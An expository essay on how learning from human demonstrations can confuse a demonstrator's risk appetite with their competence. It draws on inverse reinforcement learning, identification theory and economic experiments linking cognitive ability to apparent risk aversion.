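# Separating a demonstrator's risk appetite from competence in learning from demonstrations

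## Risk appetite, competence and learning from demonstrations

Learning from demonstrations is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns how to do a task, or what people want from it, by training on the behaviour of a demonstrator, usually a person but sometimes another system. What demonstrators do depends partly on how much risk they will accept and partly on how good they are at the task, and a record of their actions does not show how much each contributed. Economists have worked for decades on separating the two, but the problem is newer for people who train robots and language models.

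Suppose a driver stays three seconds behind the car in front on a motorway. The usual advice, according to SWOV, the Dutch road-safety institute, is two seconds, which leaves a buffer for an emergency stop. The extra second may be due to timidity. The driver may instead be bad at judging distance and think the gap is two seconds, or may know that their reactions are slow and allow for it. In that last case, an equally cautious driver with faster reactions would follow more closely.

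There is some evidence that slow or clumsy braking lengthens the gap. Vanwinsum and Brouwer (1997), in *Time Headway in Car Following and Operational Performance During Unexpected Braking*, put 16 experienced drivers in a simulator and measured their braking skill separately from their preferred gap. Drivers who braked less efficiently preferred longer gaps. In a similar experiment with 18 people, *Prefered time headway in car-following and individual differences in perceptual-motor skills*, those who kept further back also steered less accurately on a winding road and were worse at holding a constant distance behind a car that varied its speed. The samples are tiny, and a correlation cannot rule out that timid people simply get less practice at driving close. Still, the results cast doubt on inferring temperament directly from the gap, as engineers do. The driver model in *Adaptive driver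 following model that integrates perception process and driving behavior* classes gaps of 0.6 to 1.0 seconds as "radical" and gaps of 1.6 to 2.0 seconds as "conservative", so a driver who is merely following the two-second rule counts as conservative.

### Three ways of learning from people

The simplest method is behaviour cloning, in which engineers train a program on pairs of situations and actions until it copies what the demonstrator did in each situation. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that showing a robot a task can be easier or safer than writing the task down as a formula or letting the robot experiment. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that copying requires no assumption that the demonstrator acted well. This is convenient, but it is also the method's weakness, because a program that copies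 the three-second driver will leave three seconds even in a car that can brake almost instantly.

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the purpose behind a demonstrator's actions. The learner uses the demonstrator's behaviour to infer a reward function, a formula that scores how desirable each action is in each situation, and then works out its own way of scoring well. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. Its developers used 110 million trips to fit a 360-million-parameter model of how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and the resulting recommendations improved a global measure of route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. In the driving example, the method would estimate how much the cautious driver values an early arrival against a lower chance of a crash. A learner with better brakes could then choose a shorter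 gap while pursuing the same goal.

It can do so only if the researcher has the right account of how the driver gets from goals to actions, as *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) also stresses. Most researchers in the field have assumed that the demonstrator cares only about the average outcome, a complaint made in both *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (2017) and *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning* (2023). If the driver is averse to risk, a method built on that assumption has to explain the caution some other way, most likely by overestimating how much the driver minds a crash.

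In preference learning, a person compares two outputs or outcomes, such as two chatbot answers or two recordings of a drive, and picks the better one. Developers train a model to predict these choices and use it to guide the learner. The person need not be able to perform the task, so a driver's slow feet no longer affect the data, though poor judgement of distance still does. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) considers both imitation and preference modelling as ways to fit AI agents to their users' risk attitudes.

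### Risk attitude

A person's risk attitude, or risk appetite, is how they trade a better average outcome against a wider spread of outcomes. Clatterbuck and colleagues illustrate it with two diners, Nate and Kate. Both value a meal at a fashionable restaurant more than twice as highly as one at a mediocre restaurant, and both know they have about a 50 per cent chance of getting a table at the first and are certain of one at the second. Nate tries the fashionable restaurant and Kate books the mediocre one. They agree on the value of each meal and the odds of getting it, but respond differently to the uncertainty.

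Economists usually account for such differences with expected utility. Each outcome x has a utility u(x), a number for how good it is for the person, and the person picks the option with the highest average utility, each outcome counting in proportion to its probability:

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Risk attitude lies in the shape of u. If every extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, losing $50 hurts more than gaining $50 helps, and the person will turn down an even bet. If u is a straight line the person is indifferent to risk, and if it curves upwards the person seeks risk out. One of the commonest choices for u is the constant-relative-risk-aversion function:

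u(x) = x^(1−γ) / (1−γ), with u(x) = log x when γ = 1

The number γ is the person's relative risk aversion. Zero means indifference to risk, and higher values mean more caution.

Suppose someone with no other money faces a gamble that pays $50 or $150 with equal chances, $100 on average. With γ = 2 the function reduces to u(x) = −1/x, so the gamble's expected utility is ½(−1/50) + ½(−1/150) = −1/75. A certain $75 has the same utility, so the person finds it just as good as the gamble. Economists call this sure amount the gamble's certainty equivalent. This person would give up $25 of the average payoff to avoid the risk. The certainty equivalent is the full $100 with γ = 0, about $87 with γ = 1 and about $59 with γ = 5.

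The x in the formula is the person's total wealth. If the same person has $1,000 in savings and γ stays at 2, the certainty equivalent of the gamble rises from $75 to nearly $98. *Estimating Risk Preferences in the Field* (Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues, 2018) calls this dependence on wealth a major drawback, because researchers often do not know how wealthy their subjects are. They assume a plausible figure or use a stand-in such as the value of the person's home, and their estimate of γ depends on it.

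The economist Matthew Rabin raised a deeper difficulty, which Barseghyan and colleagues review. If a single utility curve governs both choices, someone who refuses an even chance of losing $10 or winning $10.10, whatever their wealth, must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any sum at all. Many people are wary of small bets but would risk $1,000 for a large enough prize. For this and other reasons, O'Donoghue and Somerville (2018), in *Modeling Risk Aversion in Economics*, urge economists to take seriously other models, in which caution can have sources other than the utility curve.

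One such source is the way people weight probabilities. Barseghyan and colleagues give an example in which households face a 5 per cent chance of losing $10,000. The average loss is $500, yet half of the households would pay $1,500 for full insurance. A strongly curved utility function can explain that figure, but so can a less curved one if households weight the 5 per cent chance as if it were 10 per cent. In this example, the first explanation requires about two and a half times as much risk aversion in the utility function as the second.

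People may also judge a prospect mainly by its worst outcomes. Conditional value at risk does this by averaging the outcomes in a chosen worst fraction of cases. For example, one route to work might always take 40 minutes, while another takes 30 minutes on 90 per cent of days, an hour on 5 per cent and two hours on the remaining 5 per cent. The second is faster on average, at 36 minutes, but averages 90 minutes in its worst tenth of cases. A commuter who looks only at the worst tenth therefore takes the first route. A smaller fraction means more caution. At 100 per cent the measure is the ordinary average, and as the fraction shrinks it approaches the worst case. In this example, the commuter prefers the first route when the fraction is below 60 per cent and the second when it is above.

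### Mistaken odds and particular fears

The insured household might treat a 5 per cent chance of loss as 10 per cent simply because it believes the chance is 10 per cent. Such a household is mistaken, and should pay less for insurance once it learns the true figure. A household that knows the figure and gives it extra weight has no such mistake to correct. The two households' purchases look identical, and Barseghyan and colleagues note that the algebra is the same too, since the same symbol can stand for a weight or a belief. The difference matters a great deal for a learner, because extra weight on a known chance is arguably part of what the person wants, while a false belief is a failure of judgement that the person would presumably not want the learner to share.

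Fear of one particular outcome is different from a general aversion to risk. A driver who has been in a rear-end collision may dread another so much that keeping a very long gap is worthwhile on expected value alone. The same driver may be comfortable holding volatile shares. One way to distinguish the two is to test whether the person is also cautious in gambles that don't involve cars. This test assumes that risk attitude is stable across different parts of life, which Barseghyan and colleagues describe as an under-researched issue.

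### Competence

Competence is how well a person does the task, and it has three parts. Judgement is how accurately the person reads the situation and the odds before choosing. Decision noise is how much the person's choices randomly depart from those that best fit their own preferences and beliefs. Execution is how reliably the person carries out the chosen action.

Darts illustrates errors of judgement, decision noise and execution. The treble twenty is worth 60 points, the most of any target, but it lies between the segments for one and five, so a player with an unsteady arm may score more by aiming where the neighbouring numbers are higher. A player who overrates their accuracy and keeps aiming at the treble twenty shows poor judgement. One who knows the better target but occasionally aims at another, out of tiredness or inattention, shows decision noise. A dart that lands two centimetres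 from where the player aimed is an error of execution.

Nieves-Rivera and Archibald (2024), in *Approximate Estimation of High-dimension Execution Skill for Dynamic Agents in Continuous Domains*, try to estimate a player's decision-making skill and execution skill from dart throws alone. The observer sees where each dart lands but not where the player aimed. Their program keeps a large set of candidate players, each with some level of both skills, and after every throw gives more weight to the candidates likely to have produced it. The method allows skill to change over time, such as when a player tires, and they have also applied it to pitchers in Major League Baseball.

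They assume that players know their true accuracy when choosing targets, so a player who misjudges it looks like one who chooses at random more often. They also score each target by its average reward and do not model risk appetite separately, so the estimate of competence includes the effects of risk appetite. A player who deliberately aims at a safe part of the board, accepting a lower average reward for a narrower spread, would therefore come out as a worse decision-maker.

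### Softmax choice and identification

To represent decision noise, Nieves-Rivera and Archibald use a formula that is standard in both economics and machine learning. Under softmax choice, a person picks option a with probability

P(a) = exp(λV(a)) / Σ exp(λV(b))

where V(a) is the value of the option to the person and the sum runs over all the options b. The parameter λ sets the noise. At λ = 0 the person chooses blindly. If one of two options is better by one unit of value, the person picks it 73 per cent of the time at λ = 1 and more than 99 per cent of the time at λ = 5. Expensive mistakes are rarer than cheap ones, which is much of the formula's appeal.

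These apparent mistakes may not be mistakes. Rawat and Rust explain that economists derive the same formula for people who never err but seem to choose at random because they act on private reasons the researcher cannot see. An early version of inverse reinforcement learning instead treated the randomness as error. When the driver suddenly drops back from three seconds to five, the driver's attention may have lapsed, or the driver may have noticed a loose ladder on the roof of the car ahead. The formula fits both explanations, but only the lapse would count against the driver's competence.

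Much of the argument depends on the term *identified*. A quantity is identified if, under stated assumptions, unlimited data of a given kind would determine it. Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, treats identification as a question that comes before any estimation. If a quantity is not identified, a larger sample of the same data will not determine it. Lewbel also stresses that identification always requires a model, and therefore assumptions, even in a pure experiment.

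The insurance example shows how a different type of data can separate the utility curve from the probability weight. Suppose that all households have the same preferences, and that researchers watch them choose, at many different prices, between one policy and no insurance. Many pairs of utility curve and probability weight will fit these choices equally well, because a more sharply bent curve can make up for a lower weight on the loss. Now suppose the households are also offered a second policy that covers half the loss. If they overweight the chance of a loss but have a straight utility curve, full cover is worth twice as much to them as half cover. If their utility curve bends, full cover is worth less than twice as much, because the first half of the cover removes the part of the risk that they mind most. Researchers can therefore use the ratio to identify the curve and the weight separately,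 as Barseghyan and colleagues prove for a broad class of utility functions. They cannot use it to determine whether the weight is an attitude or a mistaken belief.

For behaviour over time, Rawat and Rust report that actions alone do not identify both a person's rewards and their beliefs, so some information has to come from outside the data. They cite a study of professional tennis that assumed the server's reward was one for winning the game and zero for losing it. With the reward fixed, and some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, the researchers could infer what servers believed about their chances with each direction of serve. Tennis is also convenient because a game has only two results. In expected-utility terms, anyone who prefers winning to losing will choose the serve that seems most likely to win the game, however cautious they are in other matters.

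## Why the same behaviour fits many combinations of risk appetite and competence

A trader with a safe investment and a risky one to choose from has to decide how much to put at risk. A standard rule in finance, due to the economist Robert Merton, sets the share w at

w = μ/(γσ²)

where μ is the yearly gain the trader expects from the risky investment over and above the safe one, σ is its volatility (the standard deviation of its yearly return) and γ is the trader's relative risk aversion. The rule comes from weighing the expected gain, wμ, against a penalty for risk, ½γw²σ².

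Suppose the volatility is 20 per cent and an observer sees a trader keep half of a portfolio in risky shares. The trader may be bold (γ = 2) and able to find shares that gain 4 per cent. A more cautious trader (γ = 4) who could find shares that gain 8 per cent would also invest half. A trader with γ = 4 whose shares gain only 4 per cent would do the same if they mistakenly believed the gain was 8 per cent.

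| Trader | γ | Expected gain | Actual gain | Share at risk | Average return above the safe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 2 | 4% | 4% | 50% | 2% |
| Cautious and able | 4 | 8% | 8% | 50% | 4% |
| Cautious and overconfident | 4 | 8% | 4% | 50% | 2% |

Any trader whose expected gain is 2 per cent times γ will invest half, so the observer has one equation and two unknowns. Watching the traders in more volatile markets does not help, because if volatility doubled to 40 per cent, all three would cut their holdings to an eighth of the portfolio. A change of known size in the expected gain would be more useful. If an employer guaranteed an extra percentage point a year on risky holdings, the bold trader would raise the share to 62.5 per cent and the two cautious traders to only about 56 per cent. Ordinary trading records seldom contain a change whose size is known this precisely.

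Returns also carry some information, since the able trader earns 2 points a year more than the bold one, but luck can hide the difference. With half the money at risk, each portfolio has a volatility of 10 per cent, so its average return over T years has a standard error of 10/√T points. The 2-point gap takes about 100 years to reach two standard errors, the usual threshold for ruling out chance. This assumes the observer is testing one trader's record against a known benchmark. Comparing two traders with each other takes 200 years if their luck is independent. Daily figures would not reduce the time needed, because average growth over a period depends only on the values at the start and the end. Economists have nevertheless used returns to separate skill from caution among fund managers.

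The bold trader and the overconfident one hold the same share and earn the same returns, so no record of holdings and returns, however long, can distinguish them. But if the overconfident trader knew the true gain, they would follow the rule and put only a quarter of the portfolio at risk. A learner with accurate forecasts should therefore invest a quarter for that trader and half for the bold one.

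### Choices over time

Inverse reinforcement learning usually deals with chains of decisions, in which each action affects the situations a person will face next. Rawat and Rust show by counting that this makes the observer's task harder. In a problem with ten situations and three possible actions in each, the observer can learn at most how often the person takes each action in each situation. That comes to 20 independent numbers, two per situation, because the three frequencies must add up to one. To explain them, the observer needs a reward for every action in every situation, the person's beliefs about what will follow each action, and a discount factor, which sets how much less the person values later rewards. That makes more than 300 unknowns, and more data will not add to the 20 numbers.

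The observer also cannot recover the size of the rewards separately from decision noise. Under softmax choice, the odds of picking one option over another depend only on λ times the difference in their values, so doubling every value and halving λ leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. A commuter who chooses carelessly but strongly values arriving on time can behave exactly like a careful commuter who values it less. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026), a review of research on travel behaviour, includes this problem among the limits on what can be inferred from choices.

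Different combinations of risk appetite and decision noise can also produce the same behaviour. Suppose someone choosing between a certain $80 and an even chance of $50 or $150 takes the $80 on 73 per cent of occasions. If each option is valued at its certainty equivalent, the gamble is worth $75 with γ = 2, and λ = 0.2 gives the observed 73 per cent. With γ = 5 the gamble is worth only $59, but a λ of just under 0.05, which means much more noise, gives the same percentage. A second choice would distinguish the two combinations, provided that softmax correctly describes the person's errors. If the certain amount were $65, the person would take it about 12 per cent of the time under the first combination and about 57 per cent under the second.

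Even when the observer knows the noise and the person's beliefs, many different rewards lead to the same behaviour. Attach any score h(s) to each situation s, and define a new reward

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + βE[h(s′)] − h(s)

where β is the discount factor, s′ is the next situation and E is the average over the situations that might come next. The person collects a score on entering each situation and gives it back on leaving. Over a whole sequence the scores cancel, apart from that of the starting situation, which no action can change. Machine-learning researchers call this reward shaping.

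*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) presents a result that goes back to the economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar. If beliefs and the discount factor are fixed, two rewards produce the same softmax behaviour exactly when they differ by shaping. This holds however rich the data are. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous situations and actions, and adds that behaviour does not constrain the rewards in situations the demonstrator never reaches.

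Two accounts that differ only by shaping can explain why a driver usually keeps a long gap. In the first, following closely saves time worth half a point a minute but brings a 1 per cent chance each minute of a near miss, which loses 100 points. Hanging back saves no time and carries no such risk, so following closely is worse by half a point a minute on average. In the second, near misses carry no penalty, but the driver dislikes being close, which loses half a point a minute. Shaping with a score of −100 on near misses turns one account into the other (ignoring discounting), so both predict the same choices.

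If better brakes cut the learner's chance of a near miss to 0.1 per cent, close following gains 0.4 points a minute on the first account, so the learner should close up. On the second account it still loses half a point, so the learner would keep its distance for no good reason. Rawat and Rust make the same point about an autonomous vehicle that learns its rewards from city driving and may then fail on rural roads, where traffic moves differently. In their extreme case, the observer sets the reward for each action to the logarithm of how often the person takes it. This fits the behaviour perfectly, but only by assuming that the person values every habit for its own sake.

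### Assuming correct beliefs or known rewards

Economists usually reduce the number of unknowns by assuming that people's beliefs are correct, which they call rational expectations. The observer then estimates the real chance of each outcome from data and assumes the person believed the same. This removes 270 unknowns from the ten-situation problem. If the observer also knows the discount factor and the reward for one action in each situation, 20 unknown rewards remain to match the 20 observed numbers, and the rewards are identified.

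Kang regards fixing one action's reward as a normalisation that does not restrict the preferences the model can represent. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous", and the driving example supports them. Suppose the observer sets the reward for hanging back to zero in every minute, including those with a near miss. The only explanation of the driver's behaviour that fits this assumption is the wrong one, in which near misses carry no penalty. The model would reproduce the driver's choices perfectly but give bad advice to a car with better brakes.

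Assuming correct beliefs is more serious here because it rules out poor judgement from the start. An observer who measured the overconfident trader's actual gain of 4 per cent, and assumed the trader knew it, would calculate γ = 2 and mistake overconfidence for boldness. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, simulate similar errors on a grid where moves sometimes send the walker sideways. An overconfident walker underestimates the chance of slipping and takes the shortest path, beside squares with large penalties. An underconfident walker makes a long detour around penalties it was unlikely to hit. An observer who assumed both knew the odds would see the first as reckless and the second as timid.

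Rawat and Rust warn that some methods make this assumption without stating it. These methods learn directly from records of what followed each action and never estimate the odds, but they still assume the demonstrator knew them. Besides mistaken beliefs, the inferred reward can also reflect the demonstrator's circumstances. Tran and colleagues point out that an apparent preference for staying at home may reflect childcare duties or a lack of usable transport.

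One can instead assume the reward and infer the beliefs, as in the tennis study that Rawat and Rust cite. In the ten-situation problem, knowing the rewards would remove only 30 unknowns, leaving 270 beliefs to estimate from 20 numbers. For the same reason, the tennis researchers also had to restrict the form of the beliefs. They concluded that professionals serve suboptimally because their beliefs about their chances are distorted.

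In a game with only two results, that conclusion does not depend on how cautious the servers are. To measure the trader's competence in this way, however, the observer must already know the trader's risk appetite. If γ is 4, a half share implies that the trader expected a gain of 8 per cent, so an actual gain of 4 per cent shows that the trader was overconfident. If γ is 2, the same share implies an expected gain of 4 per cent, which matches the actual gain and implies sound judgement.

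### The argument of Armstrong and Mindermann

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) argues that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. The ambiguity it describes remains even if the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every possible situation, whereas watching someone in several sufficiently different environments can remove the ambiguity due to reward shaping.

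One model describes a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all of the person's rationality and biases. The observer knows the behaviour, π, and looks for pairs that satisfy p(R) = π. Competence belongs in the planner, but it is less clear where risk attitude belongs. Shah and colleagues list risk aversion among people's systematic biases, which would put it in the planner, as something for a learner to correct. An economist who represents risk aversion by the curvature of a utility function makes it part of what the person wants, and observing behaviour cannot show which treatment is right.

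A poker hand illustrates how a motive and a belief can offset each other. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat it only if he holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want to win money and think, based on the cards, that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, based on his manner, that he has the tens. These motives are opposites, but both lead her to call, so an observer can't tell from the call alone which one she has. Inspecting her reasoning might show whether she relied on the cards or on Bob's manner.

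The first step of the general argument is that every reward function R is compatible with every behaviour π, because there is always a planner that ignores R and produces π. A learner that doesn't know the reward function also can't protect itself by acting cautiously. Whatever it does, there is some reward function on which its shortfall from the best possible score is at least half the largest shortfall possible.

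A planner that ignores the reward sounds like a cheat, and the usual remedy in science is to prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates an explanation. Applying the planner to the reward yields π, so no pair that fits can be much shorter than the shortest program for π itself. But three absurd pairs come close to this minimum, because each consists of a program for π and a few extra lines:

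- The person wants nothing at all and just happens to behave this way.
- The person wants, at every moment, to do exactly what they are doing, and chooses perfectly.
- The person wants, at every moment, to avoid what they are doing, and chooses as badly as possible.

Another pair, which is harder to dismiss as a trick, reverses both the true planner and the true reward, so that the person has the opposite goals and acts against them. This pair produces the same behaviour, and its program is longer than the true pair's only by the code for two minus signs.

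The remaining step in the argument is Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture that the true pair takes longer to describe than the absurd ones. A believable account of someone's biases would have to specify, for example, how far irrelevant numbers sway the price they will pay, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. It would also have to settle what counts as a mistake, and people disagree about that even for choices under risk. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky on the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people violate expected utility theory. Participants disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

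This step is the weakest because human behaviour is very complicated, so the complexity of the true pair does not show that a shorter program could produce the same behaviour. If people act on goals through a set of biases, the shortest program for their behaviour may contain those goals and biases, in which case the absurd pairs would be slightly longer than the true one. This objection does not apply to the reversed pair, which is always about as short as the original. The observer can exclude the reversed pair only by assuming that people do not systematically act against their own goals.

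Other measures of simplicity do not solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the absurd pairs remain competitive when a program's running time is counted as well as its length, at least if the planner can read the code that computes the reward. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs but allow mixtures of them.

A preference for simpler explanations could mislead an observer of the two traders. Describing the bold trader takes one figure for the gain on the shares, while describing the overconfident trader takes two, the actual gain and what the trader believes it to be. Since both traders behave and earn alike, an observer who always chose the simpler explanation would always mistake overconfidence for a taste for risk.

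### Modest assumptions about people

People do work out each other's motives, and they often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. These assumptions go beyond a preference for simple explanations and do not come from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call them normative assumptions, and hope that a small number of them, with enough data, would be sufficient to infer the rest.

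Shah and colleagues test a version of this hope. They assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This is not enough, since someone could be perverse in the same way across all of them. They therefore also assume either that the person is close to optimal, or that the observer knows the rewards in some of the tasks and can learn the person's biases there. They then train a neural network to imitate the planning of simulated people with various biases, and use it to infer rewards from behaviour.

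Learning the biases could recover rewards better than assuming the wrong bias did. But the network was only an approximate planner, and its errors far outweighed the benefit of learning the biases, even when the observer knew some of the rewards. An exact planner with a slightly wrong model of human rationality worked better. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, learners would need to combine flexible methods with existing knowledge of human biases.

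Shah and colleagues expected better networks to improve the results, but a better network would still depend on the same assumptions. One is that people are near-optimal, which is a claim about their competence. The closer to optimal the observer assumes people are, the more of their caution the observer will attribute to risk appetite. Knowing the rewards in some tasks avoids this problem only if biases carry over to other tasks, and Shah and colleagues think people's biases probably differ between tasks. For example, a trader who judges the odds well at poker may still be overconfident about shares.

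## Random mistakes that look like risk aversion in experiments

Economists can remove some of this ambiguity in the laboratory, where they set the prizes and state the odds. If a gamble depends on the toss of a fair coin, participants have little to misjudge and need no skill to carry out their choice. That choice then depends mainly on risk attitude and decision noise. In the most common type of experiment, the noise usually doesn't average out, even over many participants.

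### The price list

That experiment uses a price list, a table of paired gambles. The best-known version is from *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (Holt and Laury, 2002). In each of ten rows, the participant chooses between a safe option that pays $2.00 or $1.60 and a risky one that pays $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize is the same for both options and rises from 10 per cent in the first row to 100 per cent in the last.

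| Row | Chance of higher prize | Average of safe option | Average of risky option | γ at which the two are equally good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | $1.64 | $0.48 | −1.71 |
| 2 | 20% | $1.68 | $0.85 | −0.95 |
| 3 | 30% | $1.72 | $1.23 | −0.49 |
| 4 | 40% | $1.76 | $1.60 | −0.14 |
| 5 | 50% | $1.80 | $1.98 | 0.15 |
| 6 | 60% | $1.84 | $2.35 | 0.41 |
| 7 | 70% | $1.88 | $2.73 | 0.68 |
| 8 | 80% | $1.92 | $3.10 | 0.97 |
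| 9 | 90% | $1.96 | $3.48 | 1.37 |
| 10 | 100% | $2.00 | $3.85 | none |

The last column applies the constant-relative-risk-aversion function to the prizes and ignores the participant's other money, as is usual in these experiments. Someone who is indifferent to risk takes the safe option in the first four rows and then switches, while a more cautious person switches later. For example, six safe choices imply a γ between 0.41 and 0.68. In the tenth row both prizes are certain, so anyone who prefers $3.85 to $2.00 should take the risky option.

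Holt and Laury found that people were risk averse even when the prizes were below $5, and became much more risk averse when the real prizes were many times larger. Raising hypothetical prizes made no significant difference.

### Why the mistakes do not cancel out

Suppose a participant would, on reflection, take the safe option in two of the ten rows, but flips each choice 20 per cent of the time. On average they make 1.6 of the two safe choices they should make, plus another 1.6 by mistake in the other eight rows. The total is 3.2, so the participant looks more cautious than they are. Someone who would take the safe option in eight rows averages 6.8 and looks bolder. In general, a person who should make k safe choices and flips a fraction f of them will average

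k + 2f(5 − k)

Mistakes therefore pull the number of safe choices towards five, the average for someone who tosses a coin in every row. A risk-neutral person makes only four safe choices on Holt and Laury's list, so someone who chose entirely at random would typically appear mildly risk averse. Testing more people makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove this bias.

Some mistakes are easy to spot because the participant switches to the risky option and then back again. Excluding these participants does not solve the problem, because someone can switch only once but in the wrong row. If they are equally likely to switch in any row, their count is also pulled towards the middle.

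### Cognitive ability and caution

This bias is central to a dispute about whether people with lower cognitive ability are more averse to risk. Several experiments suggested that they are, and *On the Relationship Between Cognitive Ability and Risk Preference* (Dohmen, Falk and colleagues, 2018) reviews the evidence. The same four economists reported the pattern in 2010 in a representative sample of German adults. They measured ability with tests of symbol-digit matching and word fluency, and the pattern remained after they adjusted for education, family background and personality. Other researchers found it among trainee truck drivers and Chilean high-school students.

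*Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences* (Mechera-Ostrovsky, Heinke and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the bias with a list of 20 choices given to German participants. Each choice was between a gamble, with an even chance of 300 or nothing, and a sure payment that started at zero and rose by 10 in each row. A risk-neutral person would take the gamble in the first 15 rows, be indifferent in the next and take the sure payment in the last four. Someone choosing by coin toss would take the sure payment about ten times and so look very cautious. If people with lower test scores make more mistakes, they will seem more risk averse on this list even if their risk attitudes are no different.

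There is good evidence that people who score lower on cognitive tests make more mistakes. Among the trainee truck drivers, those in the bottom quarter on the tests were 25 per cent more likely to switch back and forth than those in the top quarter. In a Swiss study of 672 students, which Mechera-Ostrovsky and colleagues cite, those who solved more reasoning puzzles tended to switch back and forth less (a correlation of −0.21).

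### The Danish experiments

In *Risk Aversion Relates to Cognitive Ability*, Andersson, Holm and colleagues (2016) tested the explanation by giving people two lists on which mistakes would have opposite effects. Denmark's national statistics office invited a random sample of adults aged 18 to 80, and about 11 per cent took part. In 2008, 2,334 people completed the first list online, and 1,396 of them completed the second in 2009. They played for real money and also took a reasoning test, which gave them ten minutes to solve up to 20 pattern puzzles.

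All the gambles had even odds, which kept them simple and ruled out differences in how people weight probabilities as an explanation for the results. On the first list, the safe option paid 30 or 50 Danish crowns. The risky option paid 5 crowns or a higher prize that rose from 60 to 220 over the ten rows. On the second list, the safe option paid 25 or 45 crowns, and the risky option's higher prize started at only 40 crowns and rose more slowly at first. A cautious person would therefore switch to the risky option much later on the second list.

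Someone with γ = 0.3, which is close to the sample's average, should make three safe choices on the first list and seven on the second. If they flip 20 per cent of their choices, they will average 3.8 and 6.2 safe choices, and so look too cautious on the first list and too bold on the second.

The correlations came out as predicted. On the first list, people who solved more puzzles made fewer safe choices (a correlation of −0.07 among 1,756 people). On the second, they made more safe choices (+0.11 among 1,142 people). The analysis left out anyone who always chose the same side of the list. Among the 905 people who switched at least once on both lists, the correlations were −0.12 and +0.08. More able people cannot be both more and less risk-averse than others in the same kind of gamble, so the design of the list must have produced at least one of these correlations.

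These effects are small. A one-standard-deviation increase in the puzzle score was associated with 0.14 fewer safe choices on the first list and at most 0.2 more on the second. Better-educated people also made fewer safe choices on the first list and more on the second, so claims that education makes people more willing to take risks need the same scrutiny.

Some of these mistakes may not be random. Some participants may choose a row near the middle of the list because it looks reasonable, and Andersson and colleagues note that earlier experiments with lopsided lists also fit this explanation. This affects the count in much the same way as random mistakes do, and either kind of choice is weak evidence of how much risk the person wants to take.

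### Estimating noise and risk attitude together

In the 2013 working-paper version of the study, Andersson and colleagues also fitted a structural model, which describes mathematically how preferences and noise produce each choice. They estimated γ and the amount of noise together, using the 27,920 choices made by the 1,396 people who had completed both lists.

They first assumed that everyone was equally noisy. Under that assumption, each extra puzzle solved went with a γ that was 0.008 lower, although the evidence for this was weak. When they let noise vary with ability, age, education and other characteristics, the effect on γ halved to 0.004, which was no larger than its standard error and no longer statistically significant. The link between ability and noise was much clearer, with each extra puzzle lowering the estimated noise parameter by 0.009, nine times the standard error. Solving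 five more puzzles therefore went with about a fifth less noise on average.

This is strong evidence that ability predicts noise, but weaker evidence that ability is unrelated to risk attitude. The first model's estimate of the effect on γ, −0.008 per puzzle, is within the second model's margin of error. Over ten puzzles, that effect would change γ by 0.08, which is small but not negligible when the sample average is about 0.25.

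People who scored higher on agreeableness or openness to experience were more risk averse in both models, so the flexible noise parameter did not absorb these differences in risk attitude. Letting noise vary also revealed that older people were slightly less risk averse than younger ones. The first model had missed this difference, apparently because older people also made noisier choices.

### Balanced lists

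Comparing a person's choices on the two Danish lists may help separate noise from caution. A consistent person with γ = 0.3 makes three safe choices on one list and seven on the other. A person with the same γ who flips 20 per cent of their choices averages 3.8 and 6.2. Both people average five safe choices per list, because the second person's mistakes cancel across the two lists. But the mistakes narrow the gap between the lists from four safe choices to 2.4. Andersson and colleagues tested this prediction on people who had done both lists and found a larger gap among those with higher puzzle scores.

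The cancellation is exact only for certain risk attitudes. A risk-neutral person should make two safe choices on the first Danish list and five on the second, an average of 3.5. With 20 per cent of choices flipped, the counts become 3.2 and 5, and the average rises to 4.1, so this person still looks too cautious. To balance the lists perfectly, researchers would need to know people's risk attitudes before measuring them.

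For this reason, Andersson, Holm and colleagues recommend using balanced lists with a statistical model that lets some people be noisier than others (*Robust Inference in Risk Elicitation Tasks*, 2018). When they combined the two lists but assumed equal noise, more able people still appeared significantly less risk averse. The relationship was no longer significant once they let the noise vary. This result is reassuring because they used a different formal model of error than in their earlier work, and the choice of model can change the estimated risk attitude.

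Estimating how noisy a person's choices are requires observing many of them. Some popular measures of risk attitude use only one decision per person, so they can't provide this estimate.

### The case for a remaining link

Dohmen and colleagues accept that the design of a list can bias the results, but they do not think the Danish experiments rule out a real link between ability and risk attitude. They point out that the first Danish list was the same kind that previous researchers had used, and that it reproduced the earlier finding. In their view, the experiments cannot show whether ability affects choices only through mistakes or also through risk attitude.

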